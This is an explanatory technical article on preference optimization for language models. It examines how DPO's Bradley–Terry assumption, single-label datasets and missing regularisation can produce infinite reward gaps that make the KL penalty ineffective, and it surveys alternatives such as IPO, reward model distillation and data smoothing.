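# Preference optimization objectives that drop the Bradley–Terry assumption

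## Training a language model from pairwise choices

Preference optimization trains a language model on human choices between pairs of responses, usually after the model has learned from a very large body of text and then from examples of good answers. Developers use it partly because people can often compare two answers more easily than experts can write good ones. In *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues reduced this training to a single classification loss. Their method, DPO, assumes that people's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model. Researchers have since proposed objectives that weaken or drop this assumption.

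### Labels and preference probabilities

A developer samples two responses, y and y′, to a prompt x, usually from the model before preference training. An annotator reads both and picks one. The dataset stores the prompt, the preferred response y_w and the rejected response y_l.

Most pairs get one label. *ResponseRank* (2025), a paper on learning from preference strength, used MultiPref, a dataset of 10,461 comparisons in which two crowdworkers and two experts judged every pair. For training, it kept one of each pair's four labels at random "to simulate typical RLHF data collection" (RLHF is reinforcement learning from human feedback). Datasets with several labels per pair are scarce. *Whose Gold?* (2026), which compared groups of annotators, could not use the PRISM dataset because each conversation has a single participant. It could not use HelpSteer2 either, because the release held aggregated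 scores without annotator identities, although three to five people had judged each pair, according to *Diverging Preferences* (2024). For one of its four datasets, *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) had to discard most comparisons because only one person had labelled them.

*A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* (Azar, Rowland and colleagues, 2024) defines the preference probability behind these labels, p(y ≻ y′ | x), as the chance that a randomly drawn annotator prefers y to y′ for the prompt x. A value of 0.8 therefore means that 80% of annotators would pick y. It doesn't measure how sure each annotator is, and all of them may be certain. A single label records one randomly drawn annotator's choice as 1 or 0, so a 1 shows only that the share who prefer y is above zero.

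Averaging choices across people can hide their disagreements. In *Paired Comparisons* (1982), Bradley describes an experiment from his 1952 paper with Milton Terry, in which two judges tasted roast pork from hogs on three diets. Each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge chose diet 1 in one of the ten comparisons that included it, and the second chose it in seven. When the judges' choices were pooled, the three diets won 8, 12 and 10 of their 20 comparisons, and a test found no significant difference between the diets. A separate test found significant disagreement between the judges. The pooled shares were near one half even though neither judge was indifferent.

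### The Bradley–Terry model

The Bradley–Terry model gives each item a positive strength s and sets the chance that item i beats item j to

P(i beats j) = s_i / (s_i + s_j).

With the score r = log s, the same rule reads

P(i beats j) = σ(r_i − r_j), where σ(d) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)) is the logistic function.

The preference probability p depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding a constant to all scores doesn't change it. When the difference is zero, p is 50%. The difference equals the log-odds of the preference, log(p/(1 − p)).

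Zermelo first published the rule in *Die Berechnung der Turnier-Ergebnisse als ein Maximumproblem der Wahrscheinlichkeitsrechnung* (1929), as a way to rate chess players who had not all played each other equally often. He tested it on the New York tournament of 1924. According to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*, the field then lay mostly dormant for about 25 years, and the statisticians who revived it may not have known of Zermelo's work. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry arrived at the same formula in 1952. Bradley had been working on taste tests, where people judge two samples more reliably than a whole tray. Elo chess ratings descend from the same model.

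The Bradley–Terry model adds a rule for combining percentages. Suppose a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, so the odds are 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 each. Under Bradley–Terry the odds multiply along the chain, so the odds of a against c are 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, and a must beat c 2.25/3.25 = 69.2% of the time. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that the model can be derived from this multiplication of odds and the idea that each item has a single strength.

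If 60% of annotators prefer response a to b and 60% prefer b to c, the Bradley–Terry model implies that 69.2% prefer a to c. The actual share can differ, even when each annotator ranks the three responses consistently. Suppose that, of ten annotators, two rank them a, b, c; four rank them b, a, c; and four rank them a, c, b. Six prefer a to b and six prefer b to c, but all ten prefer a to c. In other groups of ten with the same two 60% figures, as few as two people prefer a to c. The majority preferences then form a cycle, with most people preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a.

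### Link functions and misspecification

A link function turns a difference in score, or reward, into a preference probability. (Statisticians often use the name for the inverse function, from probability to score difference.) The logistic function is one of many possible link functions. Louis Thurstone's 1927 model uses the cumulative normal distribution instead. In Bradley's account of that model, each item produces a sensation that varies from one occasion to the next, and the person reports which of two sensations was stronger.

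In that account, the randomness comes from within one person, whereas in the definition Azar and colleagues use, it comes from the choice of which person to ask. Both can lead to the same formula, but an argument that one person's momentary sensations follow a bell curve is no reason to expect the opinions of a divided population to follow the same curve.

The choice of link hardly matters for probabilities in the middle of the range. If a beats b 60% of the time and b beats c 60% of the time, then a beats c 69.4% of the time under Thurstone's link and 69.2% under Bradley–Terry. Hamilton and colleagues note that the two models are usually very similar when fitted. The links differ much more near certainty. If both probabilities are 99% instead, c beats a about once in 9,800 comparisons under the logistic link and about once in 600,000 under the normal one. Data on ordinary disagreements cannot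 determine which link is right for such extreme probabilities.

Every increasing link still imposes a restriction that Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, call strong stochastic transitivity. If a beats b and b beats c at least half the time, a must beat c at least as often as the larger of those two rates. A different link can raise or lower the 69.2%, but never below 60%. No increasing link can fit a population in which only 20% prefer a to c, because the model still gives each response a single score.

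Misspecification is a mismatch between the fitted model and the process that produced the data, and more data does not fix it. Suppose a statistician collects millions of labels, spread evenly over the three pairs, from a population with the same opinions as the ten annotators above, and fits Bradley–Terry by maximum likelihood. The fitted probabilities converge to 72.5% for a over b, 72.5% for b over c and 87.5% for a over c, while the true shares are 60%, 60% and 100%. The model ranks the responses correctly, but all three probabilities are wrong.

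How well the Bradley–Terry model fits real data depends on what people are comparing. Bradley, who fitted the model to many food and consumer tests, reports that it usually fits well. In one test with four versions of a product and 372 comparisons, a formal test of fit found no evidence against it. When the model did fail, he often found that some item had a characteristic the others lacked, which may have swayed the judges whenever that item appeared. Responses from a language model differ in many such ways at once, and a single score has to cover helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as RLHF Book's *Lecture 8* points out. This is a reason to expect a worse fit than for food samples, but it doesn't prove that the fit is worse.

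Bradley–Terry is also hard to test on preference datasets. When a prompt has only two responses, the model fits one probability with one score difference, so it can match any probability strictly between 0 and 1. It becomes restrictive only when several comparisons share scores. MultiPref has about two comparisons for each of its 5,323 prompts, but comparing every pair among three responses takes three. In a language model, scores are shared mostly across prompts, because one network supplies the scores for all of them.

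### From choices to a reward, and from a reward to a policy

That network is the reward model. In the standard form of RLHF, developers take a copy of the language model, add a layer that outputs one number r(x, y), and train it to minimise

−log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)),

averaged over the dataset. This is logistic regression, with the difference in reward as the predictor. A pair with equal rewards costs 0.69. If the preferred response leads by 2 the cost falls to 0.13, and if it trails by 2 the cost rises to 2.13. When many annotators label the same pair and a share p of them choose y, the best difference for that pair is the log-odds of p: 1.39 for a share of 80%.

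The second step trains the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes π(y | x), the probability of response y to prompt x. Maximising reward alone would push the policy towards whatever the reward model scores highest, including text unlike anything the annotators saw. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training. The objective is to maximise

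average reward under π − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is the average, over responses drawn from π, of log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)). It is zero when the two policies are the same and grows as they become more different. The coefficient τ, which Rafailov and colleagues write as β, sets the strength of the penalty.

This objective has an exact solution:

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) / Z(x).

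Z(x) is the normalising constant, the sum of π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. The proof starts by dividing the objective by τ and merging the reward with the penalty, which gives the average under π of log(π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/τ)/π(y | x)). The numerator inside the logarithm equals Z(x) · π*(y | x), so the average equals log Z(x) − KL(π ‖ π*). The first term doesn't depend on π, and KL(π ‖ π*) reaches its minimum of zero exactly when π = π*, so π* maximises the objective.

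To see the effect of τ, suppose the reference policy gives two responses equal probability and their reward difference is 1.39, which corresponds to an 80% preference. The trained policy produces the preferred response 80% of the time with τ = 1 and 67% of the time with τ = 2. With τ = 0.1, the odds in favor of the preferred response are 4 to the tenth power, or more than a million to one.

### The DPO loss

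We can't compute Z(x) for a real language model because it sums over every possible text. Standard RLHF avoids computing it by using reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the policy and adjusts the policy step by step. Rafailov and colleagues found a more direct method, which starts by rearranging the exact solution to express the reward in terms of the policy.

1. Take logarithms of the solution and solve for the reward: r(x, y) = τ log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) + τ log Z(x).
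2. Write the same equation for a second response y′ and subtract. The term τ log Z(x) depends on the prompt alone, so it is identical in both equations and cancels.
3. What remains is r(x, y) − r(x, y′) = τ h(y, y′), where h(y, y′) = log(π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) − log(π*(y′ | x)/π_ref(y′ | x)).
4. Put this difference into the Bradley–Terry formula: p(y ≻ y′ | x) = σ(τ h(y, y′)).
5. Replace π* by the policy in training and fit it by maximum likelihood, as one would fit a reward model. The loss for a pair is −log σ(τ h(y_w, y_l)).

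The log-ratio gap h measures how much training has raised the log probability of one response relative to another, compared with the reference policy. Multiplying h by τ gives the implied reward gap, which is the reward difference that DPO derives from the policy. If y_w rises from 1% to 2% and y_l falls from 1% to 0.5%, h is log 4, or 1.39. Because h depends only on the relative change, it is also 1.39 if both responses fall from 1%, y_w to 0.8% and y_l to 0.2%.

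Training starts from the reference policy, where h is zero. Each update raises the log probability of y_w and lowers that of y_l, with a weight proportional to σ(−τh), so pairs that the policy still orders wrongly get the most weight. Rafailov and colleagues report that a version without the weighting could cause the language model to degenerate.

Step 2 needs a model in which only the difference between two rewards matters. Step 4 introduces the logistic function, but another link function could replace it and the cancellation would still work. DPO thus assumes both that each response has a score and that the logistic function relates score differences to choices, and these assumptions can fail separately.

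Standard RLHF with a Bradley–Terry reward model also makes both assumptions. Azar and colleagues prove that RLHF and DPO have the same optimal policy even when human preferences do not follow the Bradley–Terry model, as long as a best-fitting reward with finite values exists. Such a reward may not exist when annotators are unanimous, or seem to be because there is only one label, and the KL penalty in DPO can then have no effect.

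Later objectives bound the effect of a preference, replace the link function, or avoid scoring individual responses. Each objective may remove the error that a wrong choice model causes, or may only move it elsewhere.

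## Why DPO can ignore its penalty when preferences are near certain

The KL penalty also preserves variety. Rafailov and colleagues warn that a policy trained without it can collapse onto a single high-reward answer. Azar and colleagues argue that in DPO the penalty weakens as a preference approaches certainty and has no effect when the preference probability is exactly 1. They start from an objective that covers both RLHF and DPO.

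### A general objective

Azar and colleagues call the objective Ψ-preference optimisation, or ΨPO. It contains no reward. The developer chooses a function Ψ (psi) that turns a preference probability into a number and never decreases as the probability rises. Training then maximises

average of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′ | x)) − τ · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

In the average, the response y comes from the policy π, and the opponent y′ comes from the comparison distribution μ, which the developer uses to draw the responses shown to annotators. A response scores well if annotators often prefer it to its opponents, and Ψ sets how much each increase in the preference probability adds to the score.

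DPO corresponds to the log-odds, Ψ(p) = log(p/(1 − p)). Under Bradley–Terry, the log-odds of y against y′ equal r(y) − r(y′). Averaging over opponents gives r(y) minus the average reward under μ. That average is the same for every y, so it doesn't affect which policy is best, and dropping it leaves the RLHF objective. DPO has the same optimum as RLHF, so all three objectives lead to the same policy when Bradley–Terry holds.

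For any Ψ, the best policy has the same form as the RLHF solution, with the average of Ψ in place of the reward:

π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) · exp(average over y′ of Ψ(p(y ≻ y′)) / τ),

where ∝ means "proportional to" and the prompt x is left out for brevity. A developer who simply wants responses that most annotators prefer has no particular reason to choose log-odds for Ψ. They enter through the Bradley–Terry model.

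### Log-odds have no upper limit

Suppose one response beats an opponent 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. Their log-odds are 4.60 and 6.91, a difference of 2.31. Going from 50% to 90% adds only 2.20, so log-odds rise more from winning over those last 9 annotators in every 1,000 than from winning over 400 in the middle of the range. Going from 99.9% to 99.99% adds another 2.3, and each further nine adds about the same.

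The definition of ΨPO requires Ψ to return a real number for every probability from 0 to 1. Log-odds do not strictly qualify, because they are infinite at 0 and 1. Statements about DPO at p = 1 therefore describe the limit as p approaches 1.

### From a certain preference to an infinite reward gap

The argument has four steps:

1. Bradley–Terry sets the preference probability to σ(r(y) − r(y′)).
2. The logistic function stays below 1 for every finite input. If all annotators prefer y to y′, only an infinite reward gap fits.
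3. The optimal policy multiplies the reference policy's odds of y against y′ by exp((r(y) − r(y′))/τ).
4. An infinite gap divided by any finite τ is still infinite, so y′ gets probability 0 however large τ is.

Replacing the logistic link with Thurstone's normal link would not help, because the cumulative normal distribution also stays below 1 for every finite input. A link that reaches 1 at a finite reward gap would allow a finite solution.

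Putting all the probability on y incurs a penalty of τ · log(1/π_ref(y)). This penalty is finite for any response that the reference policy can produce, so an infinite reward outweighs it.

DPO's loss has no separate penalty term at all. In it, τ only multiplies the log-ratio gap h. If a share p of annotators prefer y, the expected loss for the pair is

−p log σ(τh) − (1 − p) log σ(−τh),

which is smallest when τh equals the log-odds of p. Wills, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization*, prove this for a model that can give every pair its own gap, with an infinite value at p = 1. In that case the second term vanishes and the first keeps falling as h grows. Doubling τ halves the gap needed to reach a given loss, but no finite gap minimises the loss.

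Other comparisons can prevent this. In the population of ten annotators from the previous section, all ten prefer a to c, but the fitted Bradley–Terry probability for that pair is 87.5%, which requires a reward gap of only 1.94. Four of the ten prefer c to b and four prefer b to a, and an unlimited gap between a and c would push the fitted probability of at least one of those preferences to zero. With τ = 10 and a uniform reference policy, DPO would assign a probability of 37% to a. ΨPO with log-odds would assign it 100%, because it averages the log-odds of each pair directly and one of them is infinite. The two objectives can therefore differ when Bradley–Terry fails, and a certain preference does not always make DPO ignore its penalty. But if a dataset has only one labelled pair per prompt, no other comparison for that prompt limits the gap.

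### Two responses and a uniform reference policy

If the reference policy again makes two responses equally likely, the trained policy produces the preferred one with probability σ(reward gap/τ). This probability falls towards 50% as τ grows, unless the gap is infinite.

| Preference probability | Reward gap | Preferred response, τ = 1 | Preferred response, τ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.386 | 80% | 53.5% |
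| 0.99 | 4.595 | 99% | 61.3% |
| 0.999 | 6.907 | 99.9% | 66.6% |
| 1 | infinite | 100% | 100% |

With τ = 1, the policy reproduces the annotators' shares, without a jump at p = 1. With τ = 10, its probability of giving the preferred response jumps from 66.6% at p = 0.999 to 100% at p = 1.

Near certainty weakens the penalty but doesn't disable it. If only one person in eight billion preferred the other response, the reward gap would be 22.8, and with τ = 10 the policy would produce the preferred response 91% of the time. Raising τ to 100 would lower that to 56%. Only a preference probability of exactly 1 makes τ irrelevant. Large populations may rarely be unanimous, but a pair labeled only once always has an observed preference probability of 1, so too few labels could also cause the failure.

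Standard RLHF also uses Bradley–Terry, but Azar and colleagues suggest that it may suffer less in practice because developers regularise the reward model. The reward model then underfits unanimous preferences, and its rewards stay finite. For example, if the reward gap reaches 3 for a pair on which everyone agrees, a policy trained with τ = 10 produces the preferred response 57% of the time. DPO has no separate reward model, so it lacks this protection. Azar and colleagues do not test this explanation experimentally.

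### The three-response experiment

Azar and colleagues also trained policies on sampled preferences. They used a bandit, a decision problem in which a policy repeatedly picks one of a few options. Here the options were three "responses" with no text. Their dataset D1 has one label for each pair: a over b, b over c, and a over c. The policy was three numbers, one per response, which a softmax converted into probabilities. They minimised the DPO loss for 18,000 steps with the Adam optimiser, using a learning rate of 0.01 and batches of nine preferences drawn with replacement. They repeated each setting with 10 random seeds.

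At every τ tested, DPO ended with a policy that always chose a. The confidence intervals were so narrow that they are hard to see in the plots, but all the repeats used the same three labels, so the intervals don't show how DPO would behave on other datasets.

The result depends on response a never losing a comparison. If the last label had been c over a, the preferences would have formed a cycle. Equal rewards for all three responses would then have minimized the DPO loss, and the policy would have stayed at the reference for every τ. When annotators are evenly split on every pair, three labels, one per pair, produce a strict ranking three times out of four, and DPO turns that chance ranking into a policy that always picks the same response.

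### What changes in a language model

The bandit experiment cannot show how DPO behaves in a language model, which Azar and colleagues leave to future work. In the bandit, every possible response appears in the dataset and has its own parameter. The policy was also trained on each label about 54,000 times, whereas a language model may be trained on each pair only once.

In the bandit, a policy that gives b and c no probability must always choose a. A language model can instead shift probability to responses outside the dataset, because the DPO loss depends only on how the preferred response changes relative to the rejected one. Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*, study datasets in which no response appears in more than one pair, with a separate parameter for each response. They prove that the log-ratio gap goes to infinity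 for every τ, so the rejected response ends with probability 0. The preferred response can have any positive probability, however small, so a policy can minimise the DPO loss while putting nearly all its probability on responses outside the dataset.

In a real language model, responses share parameters, so labels on other prompts may limit the gap for a given pair. Fisch and colleagues argue that their assumption is still fairly realistic, because models have billions of parameters and most datasets have only one or a few labels per pair.

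Training also stops long before the gap becomes infinite. Xu, Seyfioglu and Bouyarmane (2026), in *Margin Dynamics for Large Language Model Alignment*, calculate how fast the gap grows when no label is wrong and plain gradient descent takes very small steps. After training time t, the gap is roughly log(τ²t)/τ, so training ten times as long adds only 2.3/τ. In the two-response example at p = 1, their formula implies that a policy with τ = 10 needs nearly 10^16 times as long as one with τ = 1 to give the preferred response 99% probability. In any run of practical length, τ would therefore control the τ = 10 policy well. Adam, which Azar and colleagues used, divides each step by the recent size of the gradient, which offsets part of the slowdown.

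In a finite run, τ also affects how fast DPO learns. At the start of training, the gradient of the loss with respect to h has size τ/2, so a small τ produces small updates. In *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, Kruzhilov (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a language model with about four billion parameters, with plain stochastic gradient descent at four values of τ. The final KL divergence from the reference policy was 0.83 per token at τ = 0.002 and 0.54 at τ = 0.01, as expected from a stronger penalty. At τ = 0.0005, however, the policy barely moved, even though the penalty was nominally at its weakest.

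Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, ran a larger test on summaries of Reddit posts, training models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters for one pass through the data at seven values of τ. Unlike the outcome of the bandit experiment, the final KL divergence clearly depended on τ. But with weak penalties, most runs of the largest model produced their best summaries, as judged by GPT-4, within the first quarter of the data. Quality then fell while the KL divergence kept growing. This fits a loss that keeps widening the gap, but an infinite target cannot be the whole explanation, because some policies trained with IPO, whose target gap is finite, also got worse. IPO was less prone to this, though, and generally stayed closer to the reference policy.

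## Whether the cause is the Bradley–Terry model or too few labels

In Azar and colleagues' argument, DPO's infinite reward gaps could have three causes: a preference that really is certain, a preference that only looks certain because it has one label, and the lack of a separate, underfitted reward model. Changing one condition at a time shows how much each matters.

### More labels under the same choice model

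Suppose that 80% of annotators prefer y to y′ and that Bradley–Terry holds, with a true reward gap of 1.39. A developer collects n labels for the pair, of which k favour y. The DPO loss is then smallest at an implied reward gap of log(k/(n − k)). If 8 of 10 labels favour y, the gap is 1.39. With 7 it is 0.85 and with 9 it is 2.20. The gap is infinite only if all n labels agree, which happens with probability p^n + (1 − p)^n:

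| Labels per pair | All agree, p = 0.5 | All agree, p = 0.8 | All agree, p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 3 | 25% | 52% | 97% |
| 5 | 6% | 33% | 95% |
| 10 | 0.2% | 11% | 90% |

The fitted Bradley–Terry reward gap between two responses is infinite when every label favors the same one. For an 80% preference, 21 labels bring the chance of this below 1%, while a 99% preference requires 459 labels. The infinite gap is a sampling error, and more labels remove it without changing the choice model. With only one label and an 80% preference, the gap also favors the less preferred response 20% of the time.

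An experiment by Azar and colleagues shows the same failure when Bradley–Terry holds exactly. They set every true preference probability among 1,000 responses to 0.5, so equal rewards fit perfectly and the best policy is the uniform reference policy. They drew 1,000 random comparisons. Each response appears about twice on average, so by chance roughly 23% of the responses only win and another 23% only lose. At low τ, DPO pushed the probability of losing responses down to about e^−57, and at higher τ the penalty still had little effect. With 100 responses, the DPO policy moved towards the uniform one as they increased the comparisons from 100 to 1,000.

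More labels do not help when the true preference is certain, as it can be when a program produces the labels or when one answer to a sum is right and the other is wrong. *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors* (2026), for example, trains with DPO on deterministic synthetic choices and treats the Bradley–Terry likelihood as a way to fit them, not as a model of human choice. In such cases the problem is the logistic link, which never reaches 1 at any finite reward gap. The harm depends on the task. A policy that never gives the wrong answer to a sum may be what the developer wants, but in creative writing an infinite gap removes variety that the KL penalty should preserve.

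A different error, finite but permanent, arises when a population's preferences can't be described by one score per response. Wills and colleagues measure it by adding the log-odds of preferring a to b, b to c, and c to a. Under Bradley–Terry the sum is zero because the score differences cancel. If 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and only 20% prefer a to c, the sum is 0.41 + 0.41 + 1.39, or about 2.2. More labels give a more precise estimate of this sum, but neither more labels nor a larger network shrinks it. Wills and colleagues prove that, for bounded scores and preferences, the average squared sum sets a lower bound on the gap between DPO's loss and the lowest possible loss. Their analysis excludes preference probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, so it covers cases where the choice model is wrong but no score gap is infinite.

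### One label with a different loss

With a single label, replacing the logistic link with Thurstone's normal link still leads to an infinite reward gap, although widening an already large gap reduces the loss by less. At a reward gap of 3, the loss is 0.001 with the normal link and 0.049 with the logistic link. Dropping the single score for each response doesn't help either, as long as the loss stays logistic.

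A link function that reaches 1 allows a finite estimate. One example is p = (1 + d)/2 for gaps d between −1 and 1, with p constant outside that range. With this link, a single label preferring y brings the loss to zero at d = 1. If the true preference for y is 80%, the true gap is 0.6, so the estimate of 1 is still too large.

IPO, which Azar and colleagues propose instead of DPO, aims for a bounded log-ratio gap of 1/(2τ) on every labelled pair. In an example where τ is 1, the reference policy and the comparison distribution both make two responses equally likely, and 80% of annotators prefer one of them, y. If the developer knew that percentage, IPO would produce y 57% of the time. With one label, it produces y 62% of the time if the annotator was in the majority and 38% if not. The penalty works again, but the policy is still wrong for that pair, because an 80% preference can't be told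 from a 50% one with a single label.

### Separable data in logistic regression

Statisticians know the same failure from logistic regression. In their study of over-optimisation, Rafailov and colleagues write each comparison as a row of numbers, with +1 for the preferred response, −1 for the rejected one and 0 for all others. DPO then becomes a logistic regression on these rows, with one coefficient per response, the log-ratio log(π/π_ref).

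The data are separable if some set of coefficients puts every pair in the right order, which is always possible with a single labelled pair. Doubling those coefficients doubles every gap and lowers every term of the loss, so no finite coefficients minimize the loss and they grow without limit.

Some datasets that contain contradictions have no finite fit either. Suppose the responses fall into two groups, and no response in the first group loses to one in the second. Raising all scores in the first group by the same amount lowers the loss on comparisons between the groups and leaves the loss on other comparisons unchanged. A finite fit therefore requires each group to win at least once against the other, however the responses are divided into two groups.

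This condition often fails when each pair gets one label. Developers commonly generate a few responses per prompt and collect labels on one pair or on all pairs, according to *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026). Four responses make six pairs. If annotators are evenly split on each pair, the 64 possible sets of six labels are equally likely, and 40 of them leave some gap infinite. With three responses, 6 of the 8 possible sets do. Extra pairs help, but they are a weak substitute for repeated labels.

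### What a separate reward model adds

The result that RLHF and DPO share an optimum, Proposition 4 in the work of Azar and colleagues, helps to test the third explanation. Its proof is short:

1. Take any finite reward r and let π_r be the policy that maximises average reward minus the KL penalty.
2. The implied reward gaps of π_r equal the reward gaps of r, so the DPO loss of π_r equals the Bradley–Terry loss of r.
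3. Any policy π that gives every response a positive probability is the best policy for some reward, namely τ log(π/π_ref).
4. If a policy had a lower DPO loss than the one obtained from the best reward, its own implied reward would have a lower Bradley–Terry loss than the best reward, which is impossible.

The proof does not depend on how the annotators choose, so it holds even when their preferences form a cycle. An incorrect model of their choices therefore distorts RLHF and DPO in the same way.

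So if RLHF does better than DPO on the same labels, the Bradley–Terry assumption can't be the reason. The difference must come from something the proposition doesn't cover, such as regularisation of the reward model, the use of different networks for reward and policy, or imperfect optimisation. The proposition also requires a finite best reward, so it doesn't apply to the datasets on which DPO's gaps become infinite.

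The gaps can be infinite even with a separate reward model. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, construct an example with three responses whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Annotators who follow Bradley–Terry exactly compare the first response with the second 1,000 times and with the third once. The first response wins that one comparison with probability 0.73, and its fitted lead over the third is then infinite. If the third response wins instead, it gets the infinite lead, and the policy settles on a response with a true reward of 0. This error depends on one label out of 1,001. Zhu and colleagues note that the fitted rewards converge to the true ones if the dataset grows while each pair keeps its share of the comparisons.

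Their remedy keeps Bradley–Terry and changes the labels. In each pass through the data, the method updates the model and then replaces the hard labels with softer ones based on the model's predictions. The model still learns the true probabilities for pairs with many comparisons, while rare comparisons have little effect on it.

The protection in RLHF must therefore come from regularisation, which DPO can also use. Suppose a developer has one label and adds a penalty of 0.05 d² to the loss, where d is the reward gap. The loss is then lowest at a gap of about 1.6, whether d comes from a reward model or from τh. But the penalty can't make up for the missing labels. The gap is about 1.6 whether 80% of annotators prefer the first response or only half do, and about −1.6 if the one annotator happened to be in the minority.

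Fisch and colleagues tested adding a reward model back into DPO-style training. Their method, reward model distillation, first fits a reward model to the labels, then trains the policy with a squared loss so that its implied reward gaps match the reward model's. These target gaps are finite whenever the rewards are finite.

They used 30,000 comparisons of Reddit summaries, labelled by another reward model that served as an oracle and generally favoured longer summaries. They varied how often the longer summary won in the training data, from 20% to 80% of the time. When it won half the time or less, distillation produced better summaries than DPO and IPO, according to the oracle. On dialogues about helpfulness, without this artificial bias, the gain almost vanished. A policy distilled from one reward model won 48.2% of its comparisons with the DPO policy and lost the same share.

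These results support the view that a reward model can help, but finite gaps alone don't explain the benefit, because IPO's targets are finite too. IPO gives every labelled pair the same target, whereas a reward model can give a larger gap to a clear comparison than to a close one.

Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, report results that bear on the same explanation. They trained Pythia-2.8B, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters, by reinforcement learning with several kinds of reward. A judge model provided the preference labels and also measured the final win rates against the starting model. For τ = 0.1 the win rates were:

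| Reward | Helpfulness and harmlessness data | OpenAssistant data |
|---|---|---|
| The judge's log-odds | 50% | 54% |
| The judge's probability | 68% | 66% |
| A learned Bradley–Terry reward | 69% | 67% |

The judge's log-odds contain no estimation error, yet they did worse than a learned reward. This is consistent with extreme log-odds causing problems and an imperfect reward model softening them. But the learned reward also had less random noise, because it did not need a sampled opponent for each response. The ranking of the three rewards also changed at other values of τ. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that success in optimisation mattered more than the choice of reward.

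A reward model does not give full protection, because optimising a policy too far against it can reduce true quality. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a fixed "gold-standard" reward model in place of people and trained a second reward model on its labels. They then measured how the gold score changes as a policy is optimised against the second model.

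### Networks that share parameters

Because a language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, comparisons on similar prompts can act like repeated labels. Suppose that in 80 of 100 similar comparisons the annotator picked the response that included an example. If the model can't distinguish the 100 comparisons, the best-fitting reward gap for including an example is the log-odds of 80%, which is finite.

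A large enough network can tell them apart and so fit the 20 exceptions too, which makes the data separable. For a reward that is linear in fixed features, the data are always separable, whatever the labels, when no comparison is a linear combination of the others. Shared parameters therefore limit the gaps reliably only if the network is too small to fit every label or training stops before it does. Reward models show signs of the same problem. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which the loss on held-out comparisons could rise after one pass through the data.

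Sharing also creates a problem that does not arise in the bandit. Fisch and colleagues analyse a bag-of-words model, which chooses each word independently. Suppose the preferred text is "the cat sat", the rejected text is "the dog sat", and all words start out equally likely. DPO makes "cat" more likely and "dog" less likely, and nothing in the pair limits this. The probability of "the cat sat" rises until "cat" makes up about a third of all words, then falls because "the" and "sat" become too rare. The model increasingly writes "cat cat cat". The log-ratio gap between the two texts keeps growing throughout.

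Jian, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs*, found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-0.5B, a half-billion-parameter language model. The log probability of the preferred responses rose slowly and then fell, but the log probability of the rejected responses fell throughout, and the gap kept widening. They explain this with the gradients of the two log probabilities. A small step makes the preferred response more likely only if the squared length of its gradient exceeds the dot product of the two gradients. When the responses are similar, the dot product can be larger, and the step then makes both responses less likely.

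In a second experiment, Jian and colleagues asked the model for 11 × 12 and built a dataset from five correct and five incorrect answers. DPO made the correct answers more likely and the incorrect ones less likely. It also raised the probability of the model's most likely answer, which they had left out of the dataset.

Early stopping can limit all of this, but the same stopping point applies to every pair. Fisch and colleagues point out that preferred responses lose probability sooner when the two responses in a pair are similar. A run that stops early enough for those pairs may learn too little from pairs whose responses differ more.

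### Over-optimisation during training

Over-optimisation means that a policy's outputs get worse while its training objective keeps improving. Finite targets don't always prevent it, as some IPO runs by Rafailov and colleagues showed. They also tested SLiC, which performed much like DPO even though its hinge loss drops to zero once the implied reward gap reaches 1. Under IPO, by contrast, the 6.9-billion-parameter model showed little or no over-optimisation. The 1-billion-parameter model deteriorated almost at once under all three losses.

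One possible reason for the difference is that IPO also penalises gaps above its target. Training on one pair can widen the gap for another, and SLiC does nothing to reverse this.

Repeated fitting of the same label can't explain these results either, because the policies got worse during a single pass through the data.

Some of the damage may come from responses that nobody compared. Rafailov and colleagues describe a case with three possible responses and two labels that rank the first two in opposite orders. The best gap between those two is zero, and Bradley–Terry fits the labels perfectly. A policy that splits its probability evenly between them minimises the DPO loss, but so does a policy that almost always gives the third response. More labels on the same pair would not help. Rafailov and colleagues also found that DPO, IPO and SLiC all moved substantial probability to sequences outside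 the data in an artificial task with a single comparison between two sequences.

The size of the gap still seems to matter. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) reports training a Pythia model with 1 billion parameters on Reddit summaries using SimPO, which sets a target margin by which the preferred response should outscore the rejected one. Larger margins made over-optimisation worse. The effect may be smaller in DPO, which has a safeguard that SimPO lacks, a reference policy.

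Developers also can't use the loss to decide when to stop training. Zhang and Ranganath show that a model with a lower DPO loss can have a lower win rate, because the loss covers only the responses in the dataset, while the win rate depends on what the policy produces. They recommend choosing among checkpoints by win rate.

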